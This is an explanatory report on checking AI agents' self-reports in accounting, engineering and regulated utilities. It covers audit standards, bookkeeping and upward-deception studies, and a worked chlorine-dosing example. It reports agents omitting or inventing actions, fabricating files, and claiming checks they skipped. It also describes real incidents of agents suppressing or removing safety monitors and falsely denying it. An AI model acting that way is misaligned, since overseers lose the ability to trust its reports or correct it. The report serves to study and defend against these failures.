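# Deploying AI in accounting, engineering and regulated utilities when its reports of its own actions may be false

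## What assurance means, and why it depends on records

Assurance is the work of checking a claim on behalf of people who have to rely on it and cannot easily check it themselves. The best-known example is a company audit, in which managers prepare the accounts, an outside auditor tests them, and shareholders and lenders read the auditor's opinion before they commit money. Similar arrangements exist wherever the public depends on technical work it cannot inspect. A licensed engineer signs the design of a bridge, and a water company reports to a regulator on the quality of its tap water. Checkers rarely saw the work being done, so they rely on records such as invoices, bank statements, calculations and meter readings.

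Firms in these fields have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as posting a payment or changing a setting, as well as producing text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the things agents already do. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, cites a Deloitte report in which 85% of corporations intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them. Assurance is difficult because an agent usually reports on its own work, and its report can be false.

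### The agent's reply, the log and the bank

Suppose a firm tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,180. The language model inside the agent can only produce text. Separate software, called the harness, finds the request to use the payment tool in that text, passes it to the tool and returns the tool's response to the model. The harness usually also keeps a log of the exchange. Finally, the model writes, "The invoice has been paid."

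That message is a self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did, whether in a summary, a reply or a log entry it writes. The harness's log separately records a payment request for $4,180 and the response "accepted". What the bank did is distinct from both records. If "accepted" meant only that the payment had joined a queue for a second signature, and nobody signed, the log is accurate, but the self-report is false and the supplier has not been paid. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent's closing message may report a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

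The log can also fail on its own. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding work that accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the whole reply and saves a log that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in that log is true, but a reader can't tell from the log that anything is missing. The bank's statement is better evidence because it is an independent record, meaning one that neither the agent nor its harness can alter.

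### Four kinds of misreport

A misreport is a self-report or log that differs from what happened, whatever the cause or intent.

The agent may leave an action out of its report. For example, its first payment attempt times out, it tries again, both payments go through, and the summary mentions only one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared self-reports with logs across 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to about 9% of the actions taken. But the median session had 59 actions, and a report that named them all would have been as long as the log. An omission matters if knowing about the action would change what the reader does next, which is true of a second payment but not of opening the supplier's file twice.

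The agent may also invent an action, reporting a payment when it never sent a request to the payment tool. Or it may take a real action and describe it wrongly, as when it reports a queued payment as completed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. The edit was real, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for the general pattern in which the agent reports completion while the state of the system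 shows otherwise.

Lastly, the agent may claim a check that it did not do. It may report that it compared the supplier's bank details with the approved list when it never opened the list. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a research agent that reported a cross-check against a catalog of 30 items in one text and 14 in another. The code it had run contained no such catalog, but an automated grader gave the report full marks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, base their whole test on this kind of claim, such as an agent saying it read a file that it never opened. They count the claim as false even when the finished work is correct.

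The false claim of a check is arguably the most awkward of the four for professions that certify things, because a signature on a set of accounts or a drawing is largely a statement that certain checks took place. Comparing the agent's report with the bank statement will expose a missing, invented or misdescribed payment. But if the agent skipped the comparison of bank details and the details happened to be right, the money went to the right place and the report matches the statement. Only a record of what the agent opened would show that it skipped the check.

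### Error and deceit

Assurance can mostly leave open whether a system that gives a false report has made a mistake or lied, and auditors left the same question open long before AI agents existed. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for assurance work outside financial audits, defines a misstatement as a difference between the information presented and a proper measurement of what it describes. Misstatements can be intentional or unintentional, and they include omissions. Under the IAASB's standard on fraud, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), only intent separates fraud from error, and the auditor makes no legal finding that fraud occurred.

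There are two good reasons to carry this approach over to agents. A lender who relies on a false figure loses the same money either way. And with agents the evidence about intent is poor. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed. Between 10% and 25% of the time, with the exact figure varying by the instructions they had been given, the agents either supplied a value they did not have or offered a made-up excuse for not supplying it. What mattered most was whether the tool's response declared the failure, and agents that received a plain failure notice reported it honestly. A reader who saw only the invented number could not tell this from a lie. (The fraud standard would be an odd fit in any case. It defines fraud as an intentional act by individuals, such as managers, employees or third parties, and on a plain reading an agent is none of these, although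 a person who used one to deceive would be.)

The difference still matters for the design of checks, because a system that deceives may choose what to misreport. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, 20 of its reports are false, and a reviewer checks 100. If the false reports fall at random, the reviewer has about an 88% chance of checking at least one of them, whichever 100 the reviewer picks. If the reviewer always checks the 100 largest payments and the false reports all concern small ones, the chance is zero. Drawing the sample at random after the agent has reported restores the 88%. This precaution is simple, and nobody has to decide whether the agent is scheming. But a random sample of 100 would still miss a single false report about a large payment nine times in ten.

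The IAASB says that audit procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud. It also says that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the accounting records or override the controls. In this respect, an AI agent that can write to its own log is more like a manager than an employee.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

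An assurance engagement is work in which an independent practitioner tests a claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to those who rely on it. The IAASB requires at least three parties: a responsible party, who is accountable for what is being examined; the practitioner, who examines it; and the intended users, who read the conclusion. If the claim is that every supplier payment the agent made in March matched an approved invoice, the firm's management is the responsible party, an audit firm is the practitioner, and a bank that lends to the firm might be the user. The agent is part of management's process, like the accounting software, and is not one of the three parties.

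Criteria are the benchmarks for the test, which here might be the version of the firm's payment policy that applied in March. They have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the board rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A claim such as "Our agent handles invoices dependably" therefore cannot be the subject of an engagement until somebody defines "dependably".

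The practitioner then judges the evidence by its quantity and quality. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, so ten thousand more lines from the same harness would add little if the harness itself is in doubt. By the board's rules of thumb, evidence from outside the responsible party is more reliable than evidence from inside, internal evidence is more reliable when the controls around it work, and evidence the practitioner obtains directly is more reliable than evidence he or she infers. For the invoice, a statement the auditor gets directly from the bank is the most reliable, the harness's log is considerably less so, and the agent's closing message is the least reliable. Another rule of thumb, that a written record made at the time ordinarily counts for more than a later spoken account, could mislead here. An agent's log looks like strong evidence because it is written and made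 at the time, but its reliability still depends on who wrote it.

The board also allows practitioners to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. Given how often agents misreport, practitioners probably have reason to doubt an agent's unsupported report of its own actions.

A practitioner should accept an assurance engagement only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this precondition to AI agents and observes that, by default, only the agent's log records each action, so there is no independent record to check it against. A firm that considers assurance only after deployment may find that nobody can test its claims about what the agent did before then.

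A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. Materiality depends only partly on size. A $12 rounding difference in a large ledger is trivial, but a $12 payment that an agent sent to an unapproved account may matter a great deal, because it shows that the approval control does not work.

A practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as that the payments complied with the policy in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves more risk, so the practitioner words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. The threshold of materiality is the same for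 both, because it depends on what users need and not on how much work the practitioner does. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process also covers only the period examined. This limit matters more for agents than for most processes, because a supplier may replace the underlying model from one month to the next.

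The board's list of possible subjects for assurance includes non-financial ones, such as the capacity of a facility, the performance of an IT system and compliance with regulation. Most engineering checks and many utility inspections are not formal assurance engagements, but they raise the same questions about who is making a claim, what the claim is, which standard it is judged against and whose evidence supports it.

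### Who answers for the work

In accounting, the IAASB gives primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud to management and those who oversee it, usually the board of directors. The external auditor has the narrower duty of obtaining reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. A practitioner who uses an outside expert's work still has sole responsibility for the conclusion, and there seems to be little reason to apply a weaker rule when the work is an AI agent's.

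Where the law licenses engineers, the person who signs and seals a design answers for it to the licensing board and, if the structure fails, quite possibly in court. American licensing laws require that the engineer had "responsible charge" of the work being sealed. In utilities, the company that holds the license or franchise answers to its regulator for safe supply and for the truth of the reports it files, whether an employee, a contractor or software prepared them.

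People in all three sectors already check work on the assumption that whoever did it may describe it wrongly, through carelessness or otherwise. Accountants have one person enter an invoice and another release the payment, and they compare the ledger with the bank statement. A second engineer reworks the calculations for important structures. A control-room operator who sends a command to close a valve looks at the flow meter to see whether the water stopped.

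Auditing has recently strengthened its version of the assumption. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a staff note on the revised rules, explains that the board removed from the fraud standard a reference to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, so that auditors begin each audit without preconceptions. The board also removed a sentence allowing auditors to accept documents as genuine, although the general principle remains in another standard. A firm inclined to trust an AI agent because its last thousand reports were accurate could learn from the first change.

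The professions do not need a new attitude toward agents. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics and technology at ICAEW, suggests thinking of agents in terms similar to employees, with access controls and segregation of duties, but warns that simply copying the way firms manage people will not be enough. Segregation of duties, for instance, depends on different people writing different records, so that a false entry by one person fails to match the others' entries. If a firm gives a single agent access to the purchase ledger, the payment system and the supplier mailbox, that agent can write to all three, and agreement between the records may show only that the agent was consistent.

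## How AI systems misreport their own work

Researchers can measure how often an AI system misreports its work only if they know what the system really did. Most build the task themselves, so that they know the right answer or which step will fail. Less evidence comes from false reports discovered while agents were doing ordinary work. The test closest to a finance department's daily work involves bookkeeping.

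### Balance sheets that contradict their own entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the paperwork of invented businesses. Each set of documents covered a month, quarter or year and included invoices, bank statements, contracts and payment notices, some of them irrelevant. Starting from the opening balances, the model had to write the journal entries (records of each transaction and the accounts it affects), cite the documents behind each entry, and report the closing balance sheet.

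Of the 710 sets of documents, 480 were consistent, and the balance sheet scores come from these. In each of the other 230, the researchers had planted a contradiction, such as a seller charging no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. The correct response to these was to flag the problem and leave the balance sheet blank.

The researchers scored each balance sheet in two ways. They compared the model's reported balance sheet with the correct one, to the cent. They also "replayed" the model's journal entries, using ordinary accounting software to apply them to the opening balances and calculate the resulting balance sheet. Suppose a firm starts with $10,000 in cash and owes a supplier $4,180, and the model records one entry, for paying the supplier in full. Replay gives $5,820 in cash and nothing owed. If the model's own balance sheet shows $6,820 in cash, the model recorded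 the payment correctly but misreported the result.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Gap (points) | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
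| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

No model reported a correct balance sheet even half the time. For four of the six, the entries led to the correct balance sheet considerably more often than the model reported it. On at least 40% of the sets, DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. Most likely, these models are bad at adding up a long list of their own entries, since a model trying to look good would be unlikely to report a wrong balance sheet when its entries led to the right one.

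Grok-4.3's balance sheets mostly agreed with its entries, but it wrote only 40% as many entries as the documents called for. A reviewer who checked the balance sheets against the entries would have found little wrong, despite the missing entries.

In a follow-up on a smaller collection of 143 sets, the researchers told three of the models where their reported figures differed from the replayed ones. For example, they might tell a model that it had reported current assets of $48,500 when its own entries implied $51,300. They did not provide the correct answers, and each model had one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models. On 45 sets where Gemini 3 Flash had written good entries but a bad balance sheet, one such revision repaired 84%, compared with 29% when software picked the best of three fresh attempts.

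But the same messages made the models worse at noticing contradictions planted in the paperwork. Correct identification fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash (a drop that chance could explain), by 17 for Qwen 3 235B and by 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a second round of messages, the drop for Gemini 3 Flash grew to 22 points, which chance probably does not explain. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of differences leads a model that has missed a contradiction to make the figures agree instead of questioning the documents.

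The same problem appeared in an older test, AccountingBench, which the accounting-software company Penrose published in July 2025. Models had to close a company's books month after month. Their accuracy fell over successive months, and some used unrelated transactions to make the balances agree. For a firm, a false match is worse than an open discrepancy, because a bookkeeper will investigate an unexplained difference of $2,800 but has little reason to recheck an account that balances.

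The models in *FinBalance* also misstated the evidence for their entries. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. Firmer instructions about citations lowered this figure by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26, so the model was probably confusing similar documents. An auditor who follows such a citation would find a real invoice that does not support the payment, and would have to search for the right one without knowing whether it exists.

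These results come from clean, typed text about invented companies, which is tidier than real paperwork. Each main figure comes from a single run. The version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, so its 46.5% is little evidence about the best models of late 2026. The accounting seems sound, since a certified accountant reviewed all 143 sets in the smaller collection and rejected none. More importantly for this subject, the models took no actions in the main test. They only wrote an answer, and the researchers compared one part of it with another. *FinBalance* therefore measures whether a summary matches the work it summarizes, which is a narrower question than whether an agent reports truthfully that it paid a bill.

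### Failed steps reported as done

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents that did use tools. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Each task gets two scores, one based on the agent's final report and one on the full record of its steps, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when the report's score is higher. The definition doesn't mention intent and counts only errors that overstate the agent's success. The DeepSeek balance sheets, where the report was worse than the work, would not qualify.

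The researchers built 200 tasks of five types, and no agent could complete any of them as instructed. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and several Chinese models, and counted how often the agent failed to disclose the problem.

| What went wrong | What counted as a misreport | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | A definite answer with no mention of the failure | 63% | 28% and 98% |
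| The file opened but lacked the needed information | A definite answer with no mention of the gap | 76% | 55% and 90% |
| The file would not open, and another with a similar name lay beside it | An answer from the other file with no mention of the switch | 54% | 3% and 90% |
| The agent had to download a file but had no tool for it | No mention that the download had failed | 72% | 30% and 98% |
| The file to download did not exist | No mention that the file was missing | about 60% | 0% and 83% |

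In the download tasks, the agent had to find a document online, save it under a given name and then carry out a second task, which often depended on the document. In the worst cases, the agent wrote a document itself, saved it under the requested name, read it back and based its answer on it. The invented documents included medical records and policy reports. Agents fabricated a file in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and in about 45% of the tasks where the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues scored leniently, classing an agent as honest if the file or the reply gave any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 also often wrote stand-in files, but it usually labeled them, and its rates were 5% and 0%.

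The fabricated file is a bigger problem for a checker than a false sentence. A manager who doubted the agent's report and looked in the folder would find a file that the agent had also written, with the right name and plausible contents.

The agents' logs were often more accurate than their replies. In one medical task, an agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner and logged "Dose found: None", then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Anyone reading the log could have caught this, but the person who set the task saw only the answer.

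The researchers tried several remedies on three of the models with high rates. The most effective was a direct instruction not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal. It cut the rate from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, also cut the rate, by 23 to 40 percentage points. Firms might not expect this, since they often use fixed formats to make an agent's output dependable. But if an accounts department lets an agent answer only "paid" or "rejected", the agent has no option for reporting uncertainty.

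Removing the second task made agents somewhat more likely to admit a failed download, though for GLM-4.5 the change was under three points. But the rate at which agents fabricated files stayed level for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which requires a plan to deceive. Training rewards answers that look complete and helpful, so a model tends to produce one even when information is missing. And a tool's error message is often one line of text among many, which an agent may treat as a minor setback. The second suggestion fits only partly with *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where agents that received a plain notice of failure reported it honestly. In Guo and colleagues' study, broken tools also returned error messages, but most agents left the failure out. Different models or the fixed answer formats might explain the conflict,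 but neither study settles it, so a firm would be unwise to assume that clear error messages are enough.

The rates may be inaccurate because GPT-5 judged all the responses, including its own, and because models drafted the tasks before people reviewed them. But any resulting errors would have to be very large to change the general picture, since three of the five averages are above 60%.

### Results on newer models

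All 11 of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have been training against this behavior. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures in deployed models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained two models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

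These large reductions suggest that training can lower rates like those in Guo and colleagues' test. However, OpenAI warns that rare but serious failures remained after the training, and that the models may have become better at recognizing tests. In that case, part of the improvement would come from models behaving better only when they recognize a test.

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing their tests of it. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give to agents. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But the flags cover serious misbehavior in general, so an accountant can't tell from them how often Astra says a job is finished when it is not. The comparison is also relative,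 so it doesn't give either model's actual rate of misbehavior.

OpenAI also highlighted Astra's score of 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, was skeptical that this was evidence the model would never cheat. A test can miss rare misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of cases, a test of 300 cases still has about a 5% chance of finding none. A payments agent with that failure rate would file, on average, ten false reports per thousand.

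*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) reports less reassuring results than the system card. In a constructed scenario, most of the 16 recent models tested chose to suppress evidence of company fraud, although some resisted.

### False reports outside the tests

In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment in February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six AI agents that ran around the clock with real email accounts and control of their own computers. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, one researcher pressed an agent to delete an email, though it had no tool for doing so. The agent reset its local email program and reported the problem solved. The email was still on the provider's server, and the agent had only cut off its own access to it.

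The researchers were deliberately pressing the agents, so the episode can't be used to estimate how often agents make false reports. But this false report arose without a planted fault or a fake tool. The agent had taken a real and drastic action, which probably made its claim of success more convincing. Anyone with access to the mailbox could have disproved that claim in a few seconds.

The clearest case from a company's own operations came in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving agents its staff used for routine software work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both. In one, which OpenAI dates to October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed alerts from a safety monitor. The agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat system, and it truthfully told the researcher that it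 had sent none, but it did not mention that it had suppressed the alerts.

In the other incident, which came to light on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving code from one project to another. It reported the work as done without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor".

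The agent's denial matters more for assurance than its omission, because people who doubt a colleague's report usually start by asking the colleague, and auditors routinely make inquiries of management. Here the user asked specifically about a suspicion, and the agent's reply was false. An agent's answer to a follow-up question is a second self-report and deserves no more weight than the first.

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. CNA reports that the company is trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. It did not give either of the two incidents its highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically.

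These incidents are public because OpenAI chose to disclose them. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Voluntary disclosure is useful, and other companies' silence is not evidence that their agents behave better. But the disclosures do not give the total number of jobs, so an outsider cannot tell whether two false reports came from something like a hundred jobs, which would be alarming, or ten million, which would be a remarkably good record.

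Even a dedicated investigation may not uncover everything AI agents did. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

### Test conditions, plain errors and the missing rate

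Guo and colleagues broke the tools on purpose, so their 63% is the share of broken-tool tasks, not of all tasks, in which the agent failed to mention the problem. If the file-reading tool fails in 2% of a firm's jobs and the agent leaves out 63% of those failures, about 13 jobs in every thousand end with a false report. If the tool fails in 10% of jobs, 63 in every thousand do. A firm with dependable software could therefore have a much lower rate of misreports than in the test, even with the same agent.

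The objection has limits. Missing files and broken tools are ordinary events in any office, and an agent that handles thousands of documents will encounter them regularly. Tests can also make agents look better than they are, because a model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own results. The false reports in the October incidents also came from agents doing routine engineering work, with nobody trying to provoke them.

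A second objection is that most of these misreports are plain errors. This is very likely true of *FinBalance*, where the models had done better work than they reported and improved quickly when somebody pointed out the differences. It may also be true of much of the upward-deception test. The case for error is weakest for the October denial, but even there the agent could have lost track of what it had done, or what a second agent had done on its behalf.

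Addition errors should become rarer as models improve, and software can already catch them by replaying the entries. An agent that fills a gap with something plausible is harder to catch, because its output will often be internally consistent. Replaying the entries would not expose a fictitious invoice that the agent had entered correctly in the books.

No study has measured how often agents misreport their actions in live accounting, engineering or utility work. *FinBalance* uses invented companies and tests models that take no actions. The upward-deception tasks cover fields such as economics, medicine and law, and they make success impossible. The system-card figures concern software development, which may be a favorable case because programmers can often run the code to see whether it works. An agent's claim that it checked a beam calculation or inspected a year of pump readings may be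 harder to test.

A firm cannot work out from test results alone how often its agent will make false reports in actual use, because the rate depends on how often steps fail in that workplace and on what the agent can say when they do. To measure the rate, the firm would have to check a random sample of the agent's ordinary reports against independent records.

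## Stating a claim that records can settle

A firm has to decide exactly what it is claiming before it can check an agent against independent records. The claim "A person approves everything the system does" is too vague to check because it leaves out which actions count, what approval consists of, which period it covers and where the evidence is. Zhao sets out a method for rewriting such claims so that records can settle them, and uses a simplified model to prove which records a firm needs.

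A fictitious case, modeled on an invented email example in Zhao's paper, illustrates the method. A water utility has an agent that adjusts the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The agent changes the setpoint, the pumps' target dose in milligrams of chlorine per liter of water (mg/L). The utility tells its regulator, "An operator approves every dosing change our agent makes."

### Four elements to fix in advance

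Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The utility's claim might then look like this.

| Element | The dosing claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Dosing policy, version 3: a signed-in duty operator must approve a grant before each change, and the grant must name the pump and the range of setpoints allowed |
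| Actions and period | Every change the agent made to the chlorine setpoint from March 1 to March 31, 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by its harness; the grant log, written by an authorization server that the IT security team runs; the plant data historian, a database of readings and settings that the control engineers run |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

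A grant is permission for a stated action with stated details. A separate system, the authorization server, prompts the operator to sign in, records the approval and issues the grant. The agent cannot write to the server's log.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It covers one chemical and one month, and it lets an operator approve several changes at once by allowing a range. The claim had to be narrowed to make it testable, but the utility might test the narrow claim and go on advertising the broad one. A regulator should ask for the verdict and the exact claim together.

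The utility has to settle all of this before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise, it could find an unapproved change and call it a "correction" that falls outside the claim. Similarly, under the IAASB's general assurance standard, a practitioner may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

Legal duties to keep logs still leave the utility to decide which records would settle a given claim and who should write them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but, as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify either of these things.

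A properly completed form can still contain a false claim. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested an automated format check on 164 flawed copies of three invented decision records. The check rejected every copy with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope fields were blank. Brandes draws on Zhao's work to argue that no check of a record alone can establish that the record is true.

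### Three verdicts

Under Zhao's rule, the records contradict a claim if they establish that any action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The records support the claim if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

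The third verdict comes from earlier work by Nian and colleagues on judging single actions. They showed that if a policy depends on a detail that no record contains, nobody can tell from the records whether an action complied, however many events they hold. For example, if the utility's grants left out the setpoint, the log would not show whether an operator had approved 2.4 mg/L.

Zhao borrows the method's structure from assurance, with the policy in place of the criteria. The verdicts loosely resemble the conclusions a practitioner can give under the IAASB's standard, although Zhao stresses that they are not assurance opinions. "Supported" is closest to an unmodified conclusion, where the practitioner reports no material problem. "Contradicted" is closest to a qualified conclusion, where the practitioner accepts the information "except for" a stated matter, or to an adverse one, where the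 practitioner rejects it. "Undecidable" is closest to a disclaimer, where the practitioner gives no conclusion. A practitioner who can't get enough evidence must give a disclaimer, qualify the conclusion or withdraw.

The method also relies on two assertions that auditors test under ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatement. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, occurrence means that recorded transactions and events took place and "pertain to the entity", and completeness means that everything that should have been recorded was. For the utility, the auditor tests occurrence by looking in the historian for each change listed in the agent's log, which would reveal invented changes. The auditor tests completeness by checking that each change in the historian also appears in the log, which would reveal omitted ones.

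### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two dosing changes, and an operator did approve both. The utility's claim is true if the agent made only those two changes. But the log would be identical if the agent had also made a third change without approval and left it out, and the claim would then be false.

The auditor's rule uses only the records, so it must give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

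However long and orderly a log is, the agent could have left out an unapproved change, so an agent's own log can never support a claim of full compliance. Sealing the log against later edits doesn't help, because an omitted change was never in it. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records 28 times, and the harness's own seal check passed every time.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent recorded that the operator said yes, the records could be the same even if the operator said nothing. And if the approval reads "adjust chlorine" without a figure, the operator might have approved 2.0 mg/L while the agent set 2.4. To support the claim that the operator approved the action, the independent record has to show both the approval and the details that determine the action's effect.

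Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. Suppose the agent's log shows a change and a complete grant log shows no grant for it. In Zhao's model, the agent may omit actions but never records one it did not take, so the change must have happened and the claim is false, even if other records are missing. In practice, this makes an agent's log worth checking for changes made without a grant, even when it can't prove that there were none that month.

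An auditor might object that this standard of proof is too strict. Zhao's rule must not be wrong in any possible history, while even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. If an agent had omitted nothing in very many earlier jobs, its log would be some evidence that it had omitted nothing in March. The objection is fair, and the proof does not show that a particular log is likely to be incomplete. But to know the agent's past rate of omissions, the utility would already have needed an independent record to compare with the earlier logs.

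### The utility's records for March

In March, the data historian recorded 412 changes to the chlorine setpoint from the account the agent uses. The agent's log lists 411. Four of the changes show how the verdicts work.

| Change | Agent's log | Grant log | Historian | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4, from 1.8 to 2.0 mg/L | Names a grant | Operator approved up to 2.0 | Shows 2.0 | Complied |
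| March 9, from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L | Names no grant, only an on-screen confirmation | Complete, with no grant for this change | Shows 2.4 | Broke the policy |
| March 17, from 2.0 to 2.1 mg/L | Names no grant | Lost for that night | Shows 2.1 | Undecidable |
| March 26, from 2.0 to 1.7 mg/L | No entry | Complete, with no grant for this change | Shows 1.7 | Undecidable |

On March 4, the authorization server recorded the operator's approval at 10:01:40, and the historian recorded the new setpoint at 10:02:05. Both records match the agent's log, and separate systems wrote all three, so this change complied. It is one of 412 changes, and the auditor would have to match all the others before the records supported the claim.

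On March 9, the agent changed a setting to 2.4 mg/L. It asked for approval in its own chat window and logged that the operator had clicked "OK", but it never requested a grant. The server's log contains no grant for the change and is complete for the whole time in which an operator could have approved one, so the change contradicts the claim for the month. It would still contradict the claim if the server held a grant for up to 2.0 mg/L.

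The finding stands even though the operator quite possibly wanted the change, because the click is only an event that the agent's interface recorded. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, proposed ways to apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. Under the draft that replaced it, which Zhao quotes, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need to be tied to a grant. The rule that every dosing change needs a grant comes from the utility's own policy.

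A utility may have trouble buying this arrangement ready-made. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people who worked on the IETF's draft, identifies human approval in the middle of an agent's run as a gap in existing standards. The nearest standard doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval after it has started work. Approving a range of setpoints at the start of a shift would avoid some of the difficulty.

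The server's log for the night of March 17 is missing because of a storage fault. The surviving records contain no permission for the change, but the operator may have given it that night. Calling the change a violation would assume, without evidence, that the operator did not. The auditor should report the lost log as a failing, separately from the verdict on the change.

Under this rule, a utility that has broken the policy is better off losing the log than keeping it if an undecidable verdict carries no penalty. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. In a regulated utility, the company could reasonably bear it. The regulator could treat an undecidable month as a failure to demonstrate compliance, without accusing anyone of an unapproved change.

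The March 26 change is the one missing from the agent's log. The log passes its integrity check, and only the comparison with the historian reveals the gap. However, technicians use the same account for maintenance, so the historian doesn't show whether the agent or a person lowered the dose. The auditor can confirm that the change happened, but not the "pertain to the entity" part of occurrence, which here means whose action it was. The change remains undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as one showing which computer sent the command. If the agent had its own account, which would take little effort to set up, the same records would show a second violation.

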